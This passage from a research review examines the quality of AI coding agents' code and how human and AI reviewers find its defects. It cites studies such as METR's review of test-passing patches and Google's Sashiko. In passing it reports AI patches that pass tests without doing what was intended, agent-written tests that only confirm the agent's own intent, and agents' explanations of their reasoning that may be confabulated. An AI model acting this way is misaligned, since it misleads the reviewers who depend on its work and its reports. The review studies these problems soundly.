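The results differ by agent. A low revert rate is hard to interpret, since developers may choose not to revert a faulty change when an agent can write a repair in minutes.

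*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* used tracing instead, on 2,275 merged pull requests from agents and 2,275 from people. It identified bug fixes by words such as "crash" in commit messages, then searched the version history for the change that had introduced each bug. It divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. In every part, agents' pull requests contained a bug-introducing change less often than people's did, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and it was very small.

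Tracing is prone to false matches. It can attribute a bug to a change that only altered comments or formatting, according to *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026). If such errors are about equally common in both groups, they make a real difference harder to detect. The result gives reason to doubt that agents' code is much worse, but it can't rule out a gap as small as 1.3 points.

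### Signs available at merge

A project that could identify risky changes could inspect them more closely. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested whether four measures available at merge distinguished the agent pull requests that later needed a fix: time under review, number of commits, amount of code changed after the first version, and number of review items, such as comments.

Across all projects, the number of review items, the length of the review, the number of commits and the amount of later change barely helped predict which pull requests needed a fix. When a pull request that needed a fix was paired with one that didn't, the one that needed it had fewer review items in about 62% of pairs and a shorter review in about 61%, counting ties as half. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the number of commits and the amount of later change did no better than that.

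Differences between projects can hide a pattern, so the researchers also compared pull requests within the same project, adjusting for the number of files. A pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, and one with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds. Difficult changes probably attract more comments and need more repairs both before and after the merge, so the extra review is unlikely to have caused the defects.

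Doubling the number of commits, a much smaller change than a tenfold increase, would raise the odds of a fix by a factor of about 1.7. For a pull request with the average chance of a fix, that chance would go from 4.5% to about 7.5%, so most changes flagged by their number of commits would still need no fix within 30 days.

These numbers measure how the work went, not what the code does. Using the code itself improves prediction only modestly. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a model by Rahman and Shihab that predicts from the changed code whether developers will modify it later. Given one change that developers later modified and one they left alone, the model rates the modified one as more likely to be modified about 67% of the time.

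### New warnings in merged bug fixes

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) looked for problems in the code itself. They ran SonarQube, a static-analysis tool, on AIDev's Python projects before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, and counted the new warnings.

| Agent | Bug fixes | With a new warning | Total warnings | Average per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 949 | 13% | 456 | 0.5 |
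| GitHub Copilot | 106 | 21% | 235 | 2.2 |
| Devin | 100 | 26% | 99 | 1.0 |
| Cursor | 40 | 23% | 331 | 8.3 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53% | 69 | 4.6 |

Overall, 84% of the fixes added no warnings. The averages depend heavily on a few large changes. A single Cursor pull request added 233 of Cursor's 331 warnings, and without it Cursor's average would be 2.5.

The differences between agents largely disappeared when Cynthia and colleagues divided the warnings by the number of changed lines. Agents with more warnings had mostly changed more code, although Cursor's median rate remained somewhat higher. This comparison apparently covers only pull requests with warnings, since Cursor's median would otherwise be zero. That leaves nine pull requests for Cursor and eight for Claude Code, too few to rule out substantial differences.

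SonarQube classed 1,059 of the 1,190 warnings (89%) as "code smells", which are maintainability problems such as repeated text or overly complex functions. Another 83 marked security-sensitive code that someone should check. Only 48 (4%) were bugs, and nearly half of those were function calls with the wrong number of arguments. Such a call usually fails as soon as it runs, but a reviewer may not notice it in a diff that doesn't show the function's definition.

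Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality. Their data support this for maintainability, but they had no human pull requests for comparison, so they can't show that agents add more warnings than people do.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026, so they cover much newer AI systems than AIDev does.

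Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Its total volume had grown 3.1 times but its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, and human review became thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
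| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. It might have risen if human reviewers had been stopping many serious defects. AI reviewers may have caught the defects that people no longer caught, the code may have improved, or human review may never have caught many defects of the kind that lead to a revert.

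Researchers estimate that AI use multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. They identified fixes by pull request title, so some of the increase may come from AI tools writing clearer titles.

### The placebo comparison

He and colleagues tested whether AI-authored changes led to more repairs. For each merged change, they checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. The baseline rate was 45.5%, and the rate was 5.3 percentage points higher after AI-authored changes.

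However, developers who are using AI heavily open more pull requests of every kind, so more fixes will follow their changes by coincidence. To estimate this effect, the researchers used new features as a placebo outcome, since a defect in an earlier change shouldn't affect how many features follow it. If AI-authored changes had more defects, fixes should therefore increase more than features.

New features were 4.8 points more common after AI-authored changes, nearly the same increase as for fixes. He et al. put the difference between the two increases at 0.3 points, slightly less than simple subtraction gives, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78). Over 14 days, the difference was 0.6 points. More work followed AI-authored changes, but fixes did not increase disproportionately.

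The test has several weaknesses. The researchers didn't know which files each change touched, so they counted a developer's repair of a ten-year-old bug as a follow-up to that developer's work from the week before. They didn't count repairs by the developer's colleagues. The company may also have used AI for safer changes, and counting fixes and reverts misses some outages and maintenance problems.

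The test was also not precise enough to detect a small difference. A difference of 0.3 points with a p-value of 0.78 implies a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +2 points. The 1.3-point gap that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found over 30 days falls within that interval, so the two studies don't contradict each other. He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

### Why a constant rate still means more defects

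A simple formula expresses Kees Cook's point about Linux, that more code means more bugs even if each change is no worse:

changes with an escaped defect = merged changes × share with an escaped defect

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and 3% contain an escaped defect:

| Merged changes a month | Share with an escaped defect | Changes with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
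| 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| 2,000 | 1.5% | 30 |
| 3,100 | 3% | 93 |

If volume doubles, the share must halve to keep the number at 30. If volume grows 3.1 times, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, the share must fall below 1%. They estimate that AI use multiplied reverts per developer by about 1.4, even though reverts did not become a larger share of the work.

More defects may be acceptable in exchange for twice as many useful features. The company's median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the same share of faulty changes could mean fewer defects per line. But customers still experience every failure, and the engineers who respond to outages don't get twice as many hours. An agent can reduce the work of repairing a fault, but the faulty code remains in use until someone fixes it. In the AIDev data, about half of the pull requests that needed a verified fix within 30 days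 went more than a week without one.

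## Which information and tools help reviewers find more than the diff alone?

In experiments, reviewers found more defects when they were told what kind of fault to look for, or when a tool showed them how often the code had broken before. Running a change can reveal faults that reading would miss, but passing tests doesn't make reading unnecessary. Maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches they read that had passed the tests, even after an adjustment for how strict they were with human-written patches.

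### Finding the code a change affects

Change impact analysis works out which parts of a program a change could affect. A simple version starts from the changed functions, finds the code that calls them, and then finds the callers of that code. For the earlier change that made `get_stock()` return `None` for unknown items, it would list the product page, the file the reviewer needed to open. For Kurusa's line in Linux, it would list the network drivers.

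Such lists tend to be too long. *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (Gyori, Lahiri and Partush, 2016) attributes this to analyses that are coarse, recognise only a few kinds of refactoring or ignore what the change does. If 200 places in the shop's code use `get_stock()` and the change breaks three of them, a reviewer who opens ten at random has only a 14% chance of opening a broken one. If a better analysis cut the list to 12 places that included all three, any ten of them would include at least one broken one.

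Comparing how the old and new code behave can shorten the list. If a developer only renames a variable inside `get_stock()`, the function returns the same results as before and its callers need no review. *Aiding Code Change Understanding with Semantic Change Impact Analysis* (Hanam, Holmes and Mesbah, 2019) applies this kind of analysis to code review. Its experiment had 11 participants, which is too few to estimate how many more defects reviewers would find with such a tool, because one person's result moves an overall detection rate by nine percentage points.

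Even with a perfect list of places to look, reviewers still have to notice that the product page compares the stock with 0. The analysis also can't find connections outside the code it covers, such as a separate program that uses the same database or a tax rate stored on the live server.

Developers can also use impact analysis after a failure. *Change Impact Graphs*, by German, Hassan and Robles, describes a method that finds the functions developers changed during a given period and traces the effects of those changes through the rest of the system. Someone investigating a failure in unchanged code can then see which earlier changes might have caused it. This helps developers repair defects that reviewers missed, but it comes too late for the review.

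### Running the change

A reviewer who runs the application and tries a 50-dollar coupon on a 30-dollar basket sees the total without working it out from the code, but learns only about the cases they try. Automated tests can repeat many cases on every change, though they cover only the cases somebody thought of. In large organisations, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the tests may be too slow to run in full each time.

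Fuzzing, which exposed Kurusa's fault in Linux, also covers cases that nobody thought of. However, a fuzzer needs a way to recognise a failure. Crashes and memory errors are easy to detect, but a wrong price looks like any other number unless a developer supplies a rule, such as "the total is never below zero or above the subtotal". With thousands of random baskets and coupons, that rule would soon catch the mistake if a developer wrote `max` instead of `min` in the coupon change, because an oversized coupon would make the total negative. It wouldn't catch the missing store credit, since a total of zero satisfies the rule.

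Some facts exist only in the live system. In a gradual release, a company first gives the new version to a small share of its customers and can withdraw it quickly. If the shop's live tax rate is stored in the wrong form, customers will probably notice the absurd prices within hours. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a fault affects one order in 10,000 and the first group of customers places 5,000 orders, the chance of seeing it at least once is 39% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Someone also has to notice the failure, and a customer who never receives store credit may not complain.

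Releasing a change gradually limits the damage from defects that reviewers miss, but it doesn't help reviewers find more of them. It works best for changes that are easy to undo, such as a new page layout. If code has overwritten customers' addresses, withdrawing it won't restore the addresses.

### Can passing tests replace reading?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides direct evidence on whether tests catch everything that reviewers catch. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects in which a program grades each patch by running tests. Five AI models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, wrote the patches.

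The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They couldn't run CI, because the patches applied to old versions of the projects, but METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that these projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of those, so METR divided the approval rates for AI patches by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge an AI model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

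On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the share of issues that the models solved according to the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjustment, which divides the maintainers' rate by 0.68, therefore raised that rate by 10.7 points. This implies that the maintainers' rate was about 23% before the adjustment (0.227 ÷ 0.68 − 0.227 = 0.107) and that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues (0.227 + 0.349 = 0.576).

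| Author of the patches | Passed the tests | Passed and would be merged | Share of passing patches that would be merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 58% | 23% | 39% |
| People | 100% | 68% | 68% |

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for turning down a patch:

- The patch didn't fix the issue, or the fix had bugs.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

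The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed but didn't do what they were supposed to. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

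The functional objections matter most here, because each came from a maintainer who believed they had found a fault that the tests missed. Nobody independently confirmed that the maintainers were right, which an experimenter can do when the defects are planted. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, which the same projects had previously accepted. Many of those rejections were probably over small points, since the maintainers judged the human patches to be, on average, about 90% of the way to ready. Individual standards may also matter, since the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing.

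METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while people can usually revise a patch after review. Newer models may also do better. Still, the tests were not enough to decide which patches to merge, even though these were mostly small fixes, with human versions that changed about 17 lines on average.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an issue that asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function with a particular name, which a correct solution doesn't need, so many valid patches fail. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where a valid patch failed the tests, and correcting for this hardly changed its results.

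Reviewers may learn even less from passing tests in an ordinary pull request, because the agent often writes both the code and the new tests. If the agent is missing the rule that customers should get store credit, its test for an oversized coupon will check only that the total is zero. Passing that test shows only that the code does what the agent intended.

The port of Bun to Rust was unusually well suited to testing, but 19 known regressions still got through. Reviewers have less reason to skip reading the code when a project has weaker tests or is adding a feature with no earlier version.

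### Requirements, prompts and tests as guides to intent

A reviewer who has the shop's terms open beside the coupon change can see that the change leaves out store credit. Neither running the code nor analysing its callers would show this. Linking a pull request to its requirements takes the author little effort, but it helps only if somebody wrote the requirements down and kept them up to date.

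A reviewer of an agent's change could also read the prompt. Some participants in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues did so, but it isn't clear whether this helped them find faults. A prompt shows what the developer asked for, which may differ from what the shop needs. If the prompt was "stop totals from going below zero", for example, the coupon change matches it.

The agent's own account of its reasoning is less reliable. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* that it may be a confabulation, a plausible explanation that isn't the real one. A reviewer can still use it to find claims to check, such as "nothing else calls this function".

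Reviewers also want a person who can answer for the change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored pull request, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one.

Tests can also show intent, because each one gives an input and the result the author expects. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini et al., 2019) reports an experiment with 93 developers on whether reading the tests first helps. Those who did found about the same proportion of defects in the program's main code as other reviewers, but they found more defects in the tests and fewer maintainability problems in the main code. The order therefore seems to have shifted their attention without making them better at finding bugs overall. Reading an agent's tests first may still be worthwhile if the project plans to rely on their results, since a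 wrong expected value is easier to notice before the code has made it seem reasonable.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

Some aids add no information about the change and only direct the reviewer's attention. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less Is More*, tested such aids with 150 developers. They asked some developers to focus on security during the review, and gave some of these a security checklist too. The request alone made developers about eight times as likely to detect the vulnerability. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference, even when it was tailored to the change and its vulnerabilities.

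The figure of eight is probably an odds ratio, like the "seven times" in the team's 2021 study. If 20% of reviewers would find a vulnerability without being asked, multiplying the odds by eight gives 67%. That is a little more than three times as many people, which is still a large effect for one sentence of instructions.

In the 2021 experiment, a warning helped few of the developers who had missed the unchecked number. These developers had already failed to find the fault once, so the group included few people who could find it easily. A group instructed at the start includes everyone who could find the fault but wouldn't otherwise have thought to look.

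Asking reviewers to focus on security doesn't help them find other kinds of faults, such as a discount that starts at the wrong membership level, and may make them pay less attention to those faults. If the same reminder appears on every pull request, reviewers may stop noticing it, so a team could show it only on changes to login, payments or code that handles user input.

### Showing the history of the code

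Gherald is a prototype that shows reviewers how risky a change might be, based on the project's history. It displays how much experience the change's author has with the project and the changed files, and how often those files and functions have changed and contained bugs. Yu, Cogo and colleagues built it after trying a tool that predicts whether a change will introduce a defect (*Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*). On one Apache project, only 30% of the changes that tool flagged were defective, and it missed 88% of the defective ones.

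They then asked each person to review three small changes from that Apache project, a Java library. At least two of the three changes contained real defects that people had missed at first and the project's developers had found later.

| Result | With Gherald (26 people) | Without (22 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of known defects found | 30% | 12% |
| People who found at least one | 13 (50%) | 5 (23%) |

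The difference in the top row was statistically significant in a one-sided test for improvement (p = 0.03). People who used Gherald were also better at ranking the changes by risk. The results on speed were inconclusive.

The researchers calculated that the experiment needed 106 participants, but only 90 completed it, and they excluded 42 of those for reasons such as skipping tasks, taking an unusual amount of time or not fully understanding the changes. Because they excluded people after the reviews, which were done with or without Gherald, the two groups may have come to differ in ways other than their use of the tool. Gherald gave little visible help with the hardest defects, which involved unusual ways of writing numbers, but few people reviewed those changes.

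Even with Gherald, reviewers missed 70% of the known defects. The tool can show that a file often breaks, but not what a function's callers depend on or what the customer asked for. Reviewers presumably found the extra defects by reading the code already on the screen more closely.

Part of the display may also mislead reviewers of AI-written code. Gherald calculates an author's risk as follows, with each measure running from 0 to 1 relative to the project's other authors:

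author risk = 1 − (project experience + recent activity + file expertise) ÷ 3

Suppose an agent's account has submitted more changes than anyone else, including most changes to the file under review, and scores 1, 1 and 0.7. Its risk is 0.1, the same as that of a veteran maintainer with those scores. But unlike the maintainer, who remembers some of that work, the agent may start each task with no memory of it. The file's history would still be useful, since it doesn't depend on who is making the current change.

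### Sending risky changes to another reviewer

Meta has tried a similar idea on a much larger scale. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials in the company's normal review process. An AI model reads each change and estimates the probability that it will cause a failure in the live system. In the main trial, the researchers took the 5% of changes with the highest estimates and randomly assigned 7,813 to a new procedure and 7,981 to the usual one.

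Under the new procedure, the review page automatically added a reviewer who had recently worked with the relevant files or with the author. If the author tried to merge without that person's approval, a warning appeared. The author could still merge after giving a reason, or clear the warning by arranging a safe way to switch the change off.

| Measure | Relative change under the new procedure |
|---|---|
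| Comments by reviewers | +6.2% |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9.0% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | +1.0% |
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
| Final versions that scored below the risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Time from submission to merge | +0.45% |

In the other trial, the researchers replaced the method for choosing the extra reviewer. Reviewers chosen by the new method wrote 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more changes than those chosen by the old one, but the share of changes that ended up below the risk threshold didn't detectably improve.

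These trials randomly assigned changes to the new procedure, so they show more reliably than most studies of real projects that it altered people's behaviour. They don't show that it prevented failures, and Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that comments and risk scores are only proxies for that. The risk score is an especially awkward measure of success because code authors could avoid the extra approval by lowering it. They could do this by fixing a real fault or just by rearranging the code until the model rated it as safer.

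A trial that measured failures directly would have to be much bigger. Suppose 2% of these high-risk changes normally cause a failure and the new procedure prevents a tenth of those failures. With groups of this size, the expected counts are about 160 failures under the usual procedure and 141 under the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers would need more than 70,000 high-risk changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement.

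An extra reviewer can supply some of what a diff leaves out if they know the callers or remember an earlier failure, as Slaby did with the console patch in Linux. Reviewers who recently worked on the files are more likely to have this knowledge. However, the method relies on the model to pick out the dangerous changes, so a one-line edit that looks harmless may never reach the extra reviewer.

### What reviewers of AI-written changes ask for

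In a workshop with JetBrains, which makes programming tools, Heander and colleagues asked 17 practitioners what they need. The participants listed 64 difficulties in reviewing AI-written changes that span several files. The most common were broken code, with 13 mentions, and code that didn't match the developer's intent, with eight. When the participants voted on which groups of problems were dangerous, 12 of the 17 votes went to problems with trust. One complaint was that an agent presents all parts of a change with the same confidence, so reviewers can't tell which parts deserve the most attention.

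Seven of the participants returned to design a better review tool. Their design had three levels of detail: an overview of the whole change, each file, and individual pieces of code. The tool would mark risky files and lines, and could guide the reviewer through the change.

Heander and colleagues then showed an animated demonstration to practitioners, including some from the workshops, and surveyed them. They received 97 responses but discarded 54 that appeared to be AI-generated. Of the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall effort and 52% expected it to make it easier to judge trust. Average ratings for the three levels ranged from 3.50 to 3.91 out of 5.

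These results measure needs and opinions, not defects found. The respondents watched a demonstration but did not review anything with the tool, and about a third had taken part in the earlier workshops. A tool that people expect to save effort could also lead them to read less. Tufano and colleagues observed a related risk when developers started from an AI-written review, because they mostly looked at the places it pointed out.

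The design also leaves out the two most common complaints, broken code and mismatched intent, because Heander and colleagues argue that it is better to deal with them while the agent is writing the change than during review. Preventing such faults would take less work, but reviewers still have to find any that remain. Marking the riskiest lines of the coupon change might persuade a reviewer to read them twice, but the reviewer would still have to learn about the shop's promise of store credit from another source.

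## Can AI reviewers find what human reviewers miss?

AI reviewers can find some of the defects that people miss. According to its developers, Google's Sashiko, which reviews Linux kernel patches, found 53.6% of a set of bugs that human reviewers had missed. It is less certain that people find more with an AI reviewer's help. In a 2024 experiment, developers who started from an AI-written review found no more planted issues than those who worked alone.

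### What an AI reviewer has to go on

An AI reviewer sends code to a language model, along with instructions for reviewing it, and posts the answer as comments. Some tools send only the diff, while others let the model search the repository or run the program. In the online shop, each addition would make it possible to find different faults:

| What the AI reviewer has | A fault it could find | A fault it would probably still miss |
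|---|---|---|
| The diff and its description | `max` instead of `min` in the coupon change | The product page that expects 0 for unknown items |
| The whole repository | The product page | A price that goes wrong only when the program runs |
| The repository and tools to run the code | The wrong price, if it tries that case | The promise of store credit, if nobody wrote it down |

An AI reviewer that has only the diff lacks the same facts as a person in that position. The model may recall public code, such as the Linux drivers, from its training, but what it recalls can be wrong or out of date and won't include the company's private code.

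Sashiko sends the model much more than the patch, including related commits and the contents of other files. It works in nine stages. The first seven check different aspects of the patch, such as whether the code matches its description, how it handles memory and whether it is safe when other code runs at the same time. The memory stage looks for use-after-free faults like the one Kurusa's line introduced. The eighth stage removes duplicates and tries to prove or disprove each concern, and the ninth writes an email to the mailing list. In an example from Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026), reviewing a patch used about 1.8 million input tokens (short pieces of text) and produced about 2,500 output tokens. Much of the input was presumably the same code, sent again at each stage.

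The Claude Code team also lets its AI reviewers run the software. According to *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, Claude runs the tests and builds the program before anyone opens a pull request. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, comparing the diff with the whole repository and with the stated purpose of the change. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system posts only those with enough support. Voting should reduce false alarms, but it could also discard a real bug that only one agent noticed.

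Reviewing code outside the diff also takes effort. InfoQ reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

### An experiment with AI-written reviews

Tufano and colleagues tested whether an AI review helps the person who starts from it. Their 29 developers reviewed whole programs of 75 to 528 lines, which they could run, so this was not diff-only review. The developers worked under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

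- They had no AI review.
- They had a review by ChatGPT, which used the GPT-4 model.
- They had a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had prepared it themselves but told the developers that a tool had generated it.

| Result | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
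| Issues of any kind reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines that anyone commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

On average, ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues. With these reviews, the developers reported 50%, so they added roughly one in seven of the issues that ChatGPT had missed. If they had found half of the missed issues, as they did without help, they would have reported about 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5). These estimates are rough because they mix averages with medians.

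One explanation is that the comments drew the developers' attention away from other parts of the code. This is supported by the fact that people who started from ChatGPT's review together commented on fewer distinct lines. Another explanation, which may also be true, is that ChatGPT found the issues that people find easily and left them the hard ones.

The additional issues in the ChatGPT condition were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity on a scale from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, while ChatGPT's other findings averaged 1.6. In one program, ChatGPT missed a bug that made hexadecimal conversion use base 8 instead of base 16.

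The differences in time could be due to chance, but there is no sign that either kind of review saved time. Developers still had to read the comments and check them against the code. This matters for newer AI systems because the third condition simulated a tool that finds every planted issue, and even that didn't make developers faster. Every comment in that condition was correct, so it doesn't show how developers would treat a tool that is only usually right.

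Tufano and colleagues warn that their experiment may be too small to detect real differences and call for replications. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of 2026, which would probably find more than 42% of the issues. Existing comments can also help reviewers instead of narrowing their attention. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 85 people by Spadini and colleagues, in which existing comments helped reviewers find particular kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

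### How often developers adopt AI suggestions

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects, covering 2022 to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. A suggestion counted as adopted if a later commit moved the code closer to it and the change survived until the merge.

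The adoption rate doesn't measure how often the suggestions were correct. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted, to find out why:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was wrong or would break the code | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem in another way | 24.0% |
| The suggestion was unnecessary, or the code already dealt with it | 16.4% |
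| The developer claimed to have fixed it, but no commit shows this | 11.2% |
| The developer preferred another implementation or style | 10.2% |
| The developer put it off, or the reply was unclear | 9.5% |

In about a quarter of these cases, the AI reviewer had apparently found a real problem but proposed a fix the developer didn't want. Developers can also adopt a wrong suggestion, as participants did in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. The reasons come from conversations in which somebody replied, but at least 85% of conversations that an AI agent started ended after its first comment. Some of the ignored suggestions may have been right.

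AI agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so despite the difference in adoption rates, developers adopted about 14,600 from AI agents and 14,500 from people. For suggestions about defects, they adopted about 5,500 from AI agents (16.7% of 33,019) and 330 from people (53.7% of 616). This exaggerates the difference in defects found, because people often describe a bug in words without writing the replacement code. The projects also used AI reviewers heavily. Still, AI agents can provide many useful fixes even with a low adoption rate, though developers also received about 27,500 defect suggestions from them that they didn't adopt.

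People wrote a wider range of comments than AI agents did. Over 95% of the agents' comments proposed improvements or reported defects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand the change, such as asking why it removed a particular test credential. Such a question can reveal that the author misunderstood the task, even if the code has no visible fault. When people reviewed agent-written code, the share was only 17%.

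When people reviewed agents' code, their conversations had 11.8% more rounds than when they reviewed human-written code, though more rounds don't necessarily mean closer scrutiny. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move part of its change to a separate pull request, then explained that it couldn't create one. Of the conversations about agents' code, 17.5% led to a related change without any reply from an AI agent, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. The 17.5% excludes the roughly two-thirds of conversations about agents' code in which an agent replied, some of which also led to changes.

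### Noise in AI comments

A reviewer that posts many unhelpful comments can make the useful ones easy to miss. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues looked for this problem in AIDev in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (April 2026). They compared pull requests that had review comments but no formal verdict. Maintainers merged 45.2% of the 281 that only review bots had commented on, and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on.

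They then measured noise in the 98 bot-reviewed pull requests that maintainers had closed without merging:

signal ratio = comments about important problems ÷ all comments

The researchers used keywords to identify comments about important problems, such as crashes, security flaws and poor performance, and checked the matches by hand. In 60% of these pull requests, at most 30% of the bot comments were about such problems.

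Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noise contributes substantially to pull requests being abandoned, but their data can't show this. They didn't calculate the ratio for the 127 bot-reviewed pull requests that maintainers merged, which may have been just as noisy. People may also have ignored some pull requests because nobody wanted the change, which would explain why those pull requests had no human comments and weren't merged.

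The measure of noise is also crude. A comment saying that a customer should get store credit might contain none of the keywords, and a pull request with one comment can only score 0% or 100%. Some of the bots may not be AI reviewers in the usual sense. The most common one, found in 36 of the 98 pull requests, posts alerts from GitHub's security scanning, much of which applies fixed rules without a language model. The study is better evidence that automated comments are often about minor matters than that AI reviewers cause good changes to be rejected.

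### Sashiko and the bugs that people missed

Sashiko, an AI code reviewer, provides the most direct test of whether AI can find what human reviewers miss. Roman Gushchin, an engineer on Google's Linux team, announced it in March 2026. According to Conffab, Google pays for it to review every patch sent to the main Linux kernel mailing list.

To test Sashiko, its developers took the 1,000 most recent kernel commits tagged as fixes for earlier changes, so each one pointed to a bug that someone had found after the merge. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of these bugs. The developers measured this themselves, and their benchmark program uses another AI system to judge whether a finding matches the known bug. Results also vary between runs, so Sashiko may miss a bug it found before.

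Sashiko's documentation describes this as "already above the human level" in some sense, because human reviewers had missed all of the bugs. But human reviewers score zero on this test by design, since it leaves out every bug they caught. Sashiko might miss many of those. Suppose a set of patches contains 100 bugs and reviewers catch 60. If Sashiko finds 53.6% of the other 40, that adds about 21:

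| Share of the reviewers' 60 that Sashiko finds | Bugs that Sashiko finds alone | Bugs that reviewers and Sashiko find together |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39 | 81 |
| 65% | 60 | 81 |
| 90% | 75 | 81 |

The test is therefore good evidence for using Sashiko alongside human reviewers, if they keep reading as carefully as before. It is not evidence for replacing them, because Sashiko alone could find anywhere from far fewer bugs than they do to somewhat more. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered yet, which may be harder for an AI reviewer to find too.

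The false-alarm rate is more contentious. Sashiko's developers put it "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and say most of the false alarms are debatable. Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, wanted to make Sashiko mandatory in his review process. According to *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes, another kernel developer, objected that this figure counts reviews, not individual comments.

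The share of reviews that identify a real bug can differ greatly from the share of comments that are correct. Suppose Sashiko writes ten reviews with three comments each, and six of the reviews identify a real bug. If each of those six contains only one correct comment, 6 of the 30 comments are right (20%). If all their comments are correct, 18 are right (60%). Between 40% and 80% of the comments would then be false alarms, well above the project's estimate. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as a false alarm.

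LWN reports that Stoakes considered Sashiko promising but objected to Morton's demand that developers respond to every point it raises. He argued that the tool can produce endless reviews, each taking up someone's time, and that the maintainers were already overworked. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that by October the kernel project was also using an AI system from Meta for reviews.

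AI reviewers can raise fewer false alarms by reporting only high-confidence findings, but they then miss more issues. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes online, looked up the leaderboard of GitHub's ReviewBench in October. The leading entry, a version of GitHub's Copilot, was right in 87.8% of its reports but found only 26% of the known issues. These figures need checking, since an AI agent collected them and GitHub runs the benchmark that its product leads. They also can't be compared directly with Sashiko's 53.6%, which comes from a different set of bugs.

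### When the same model writes and reviews the code

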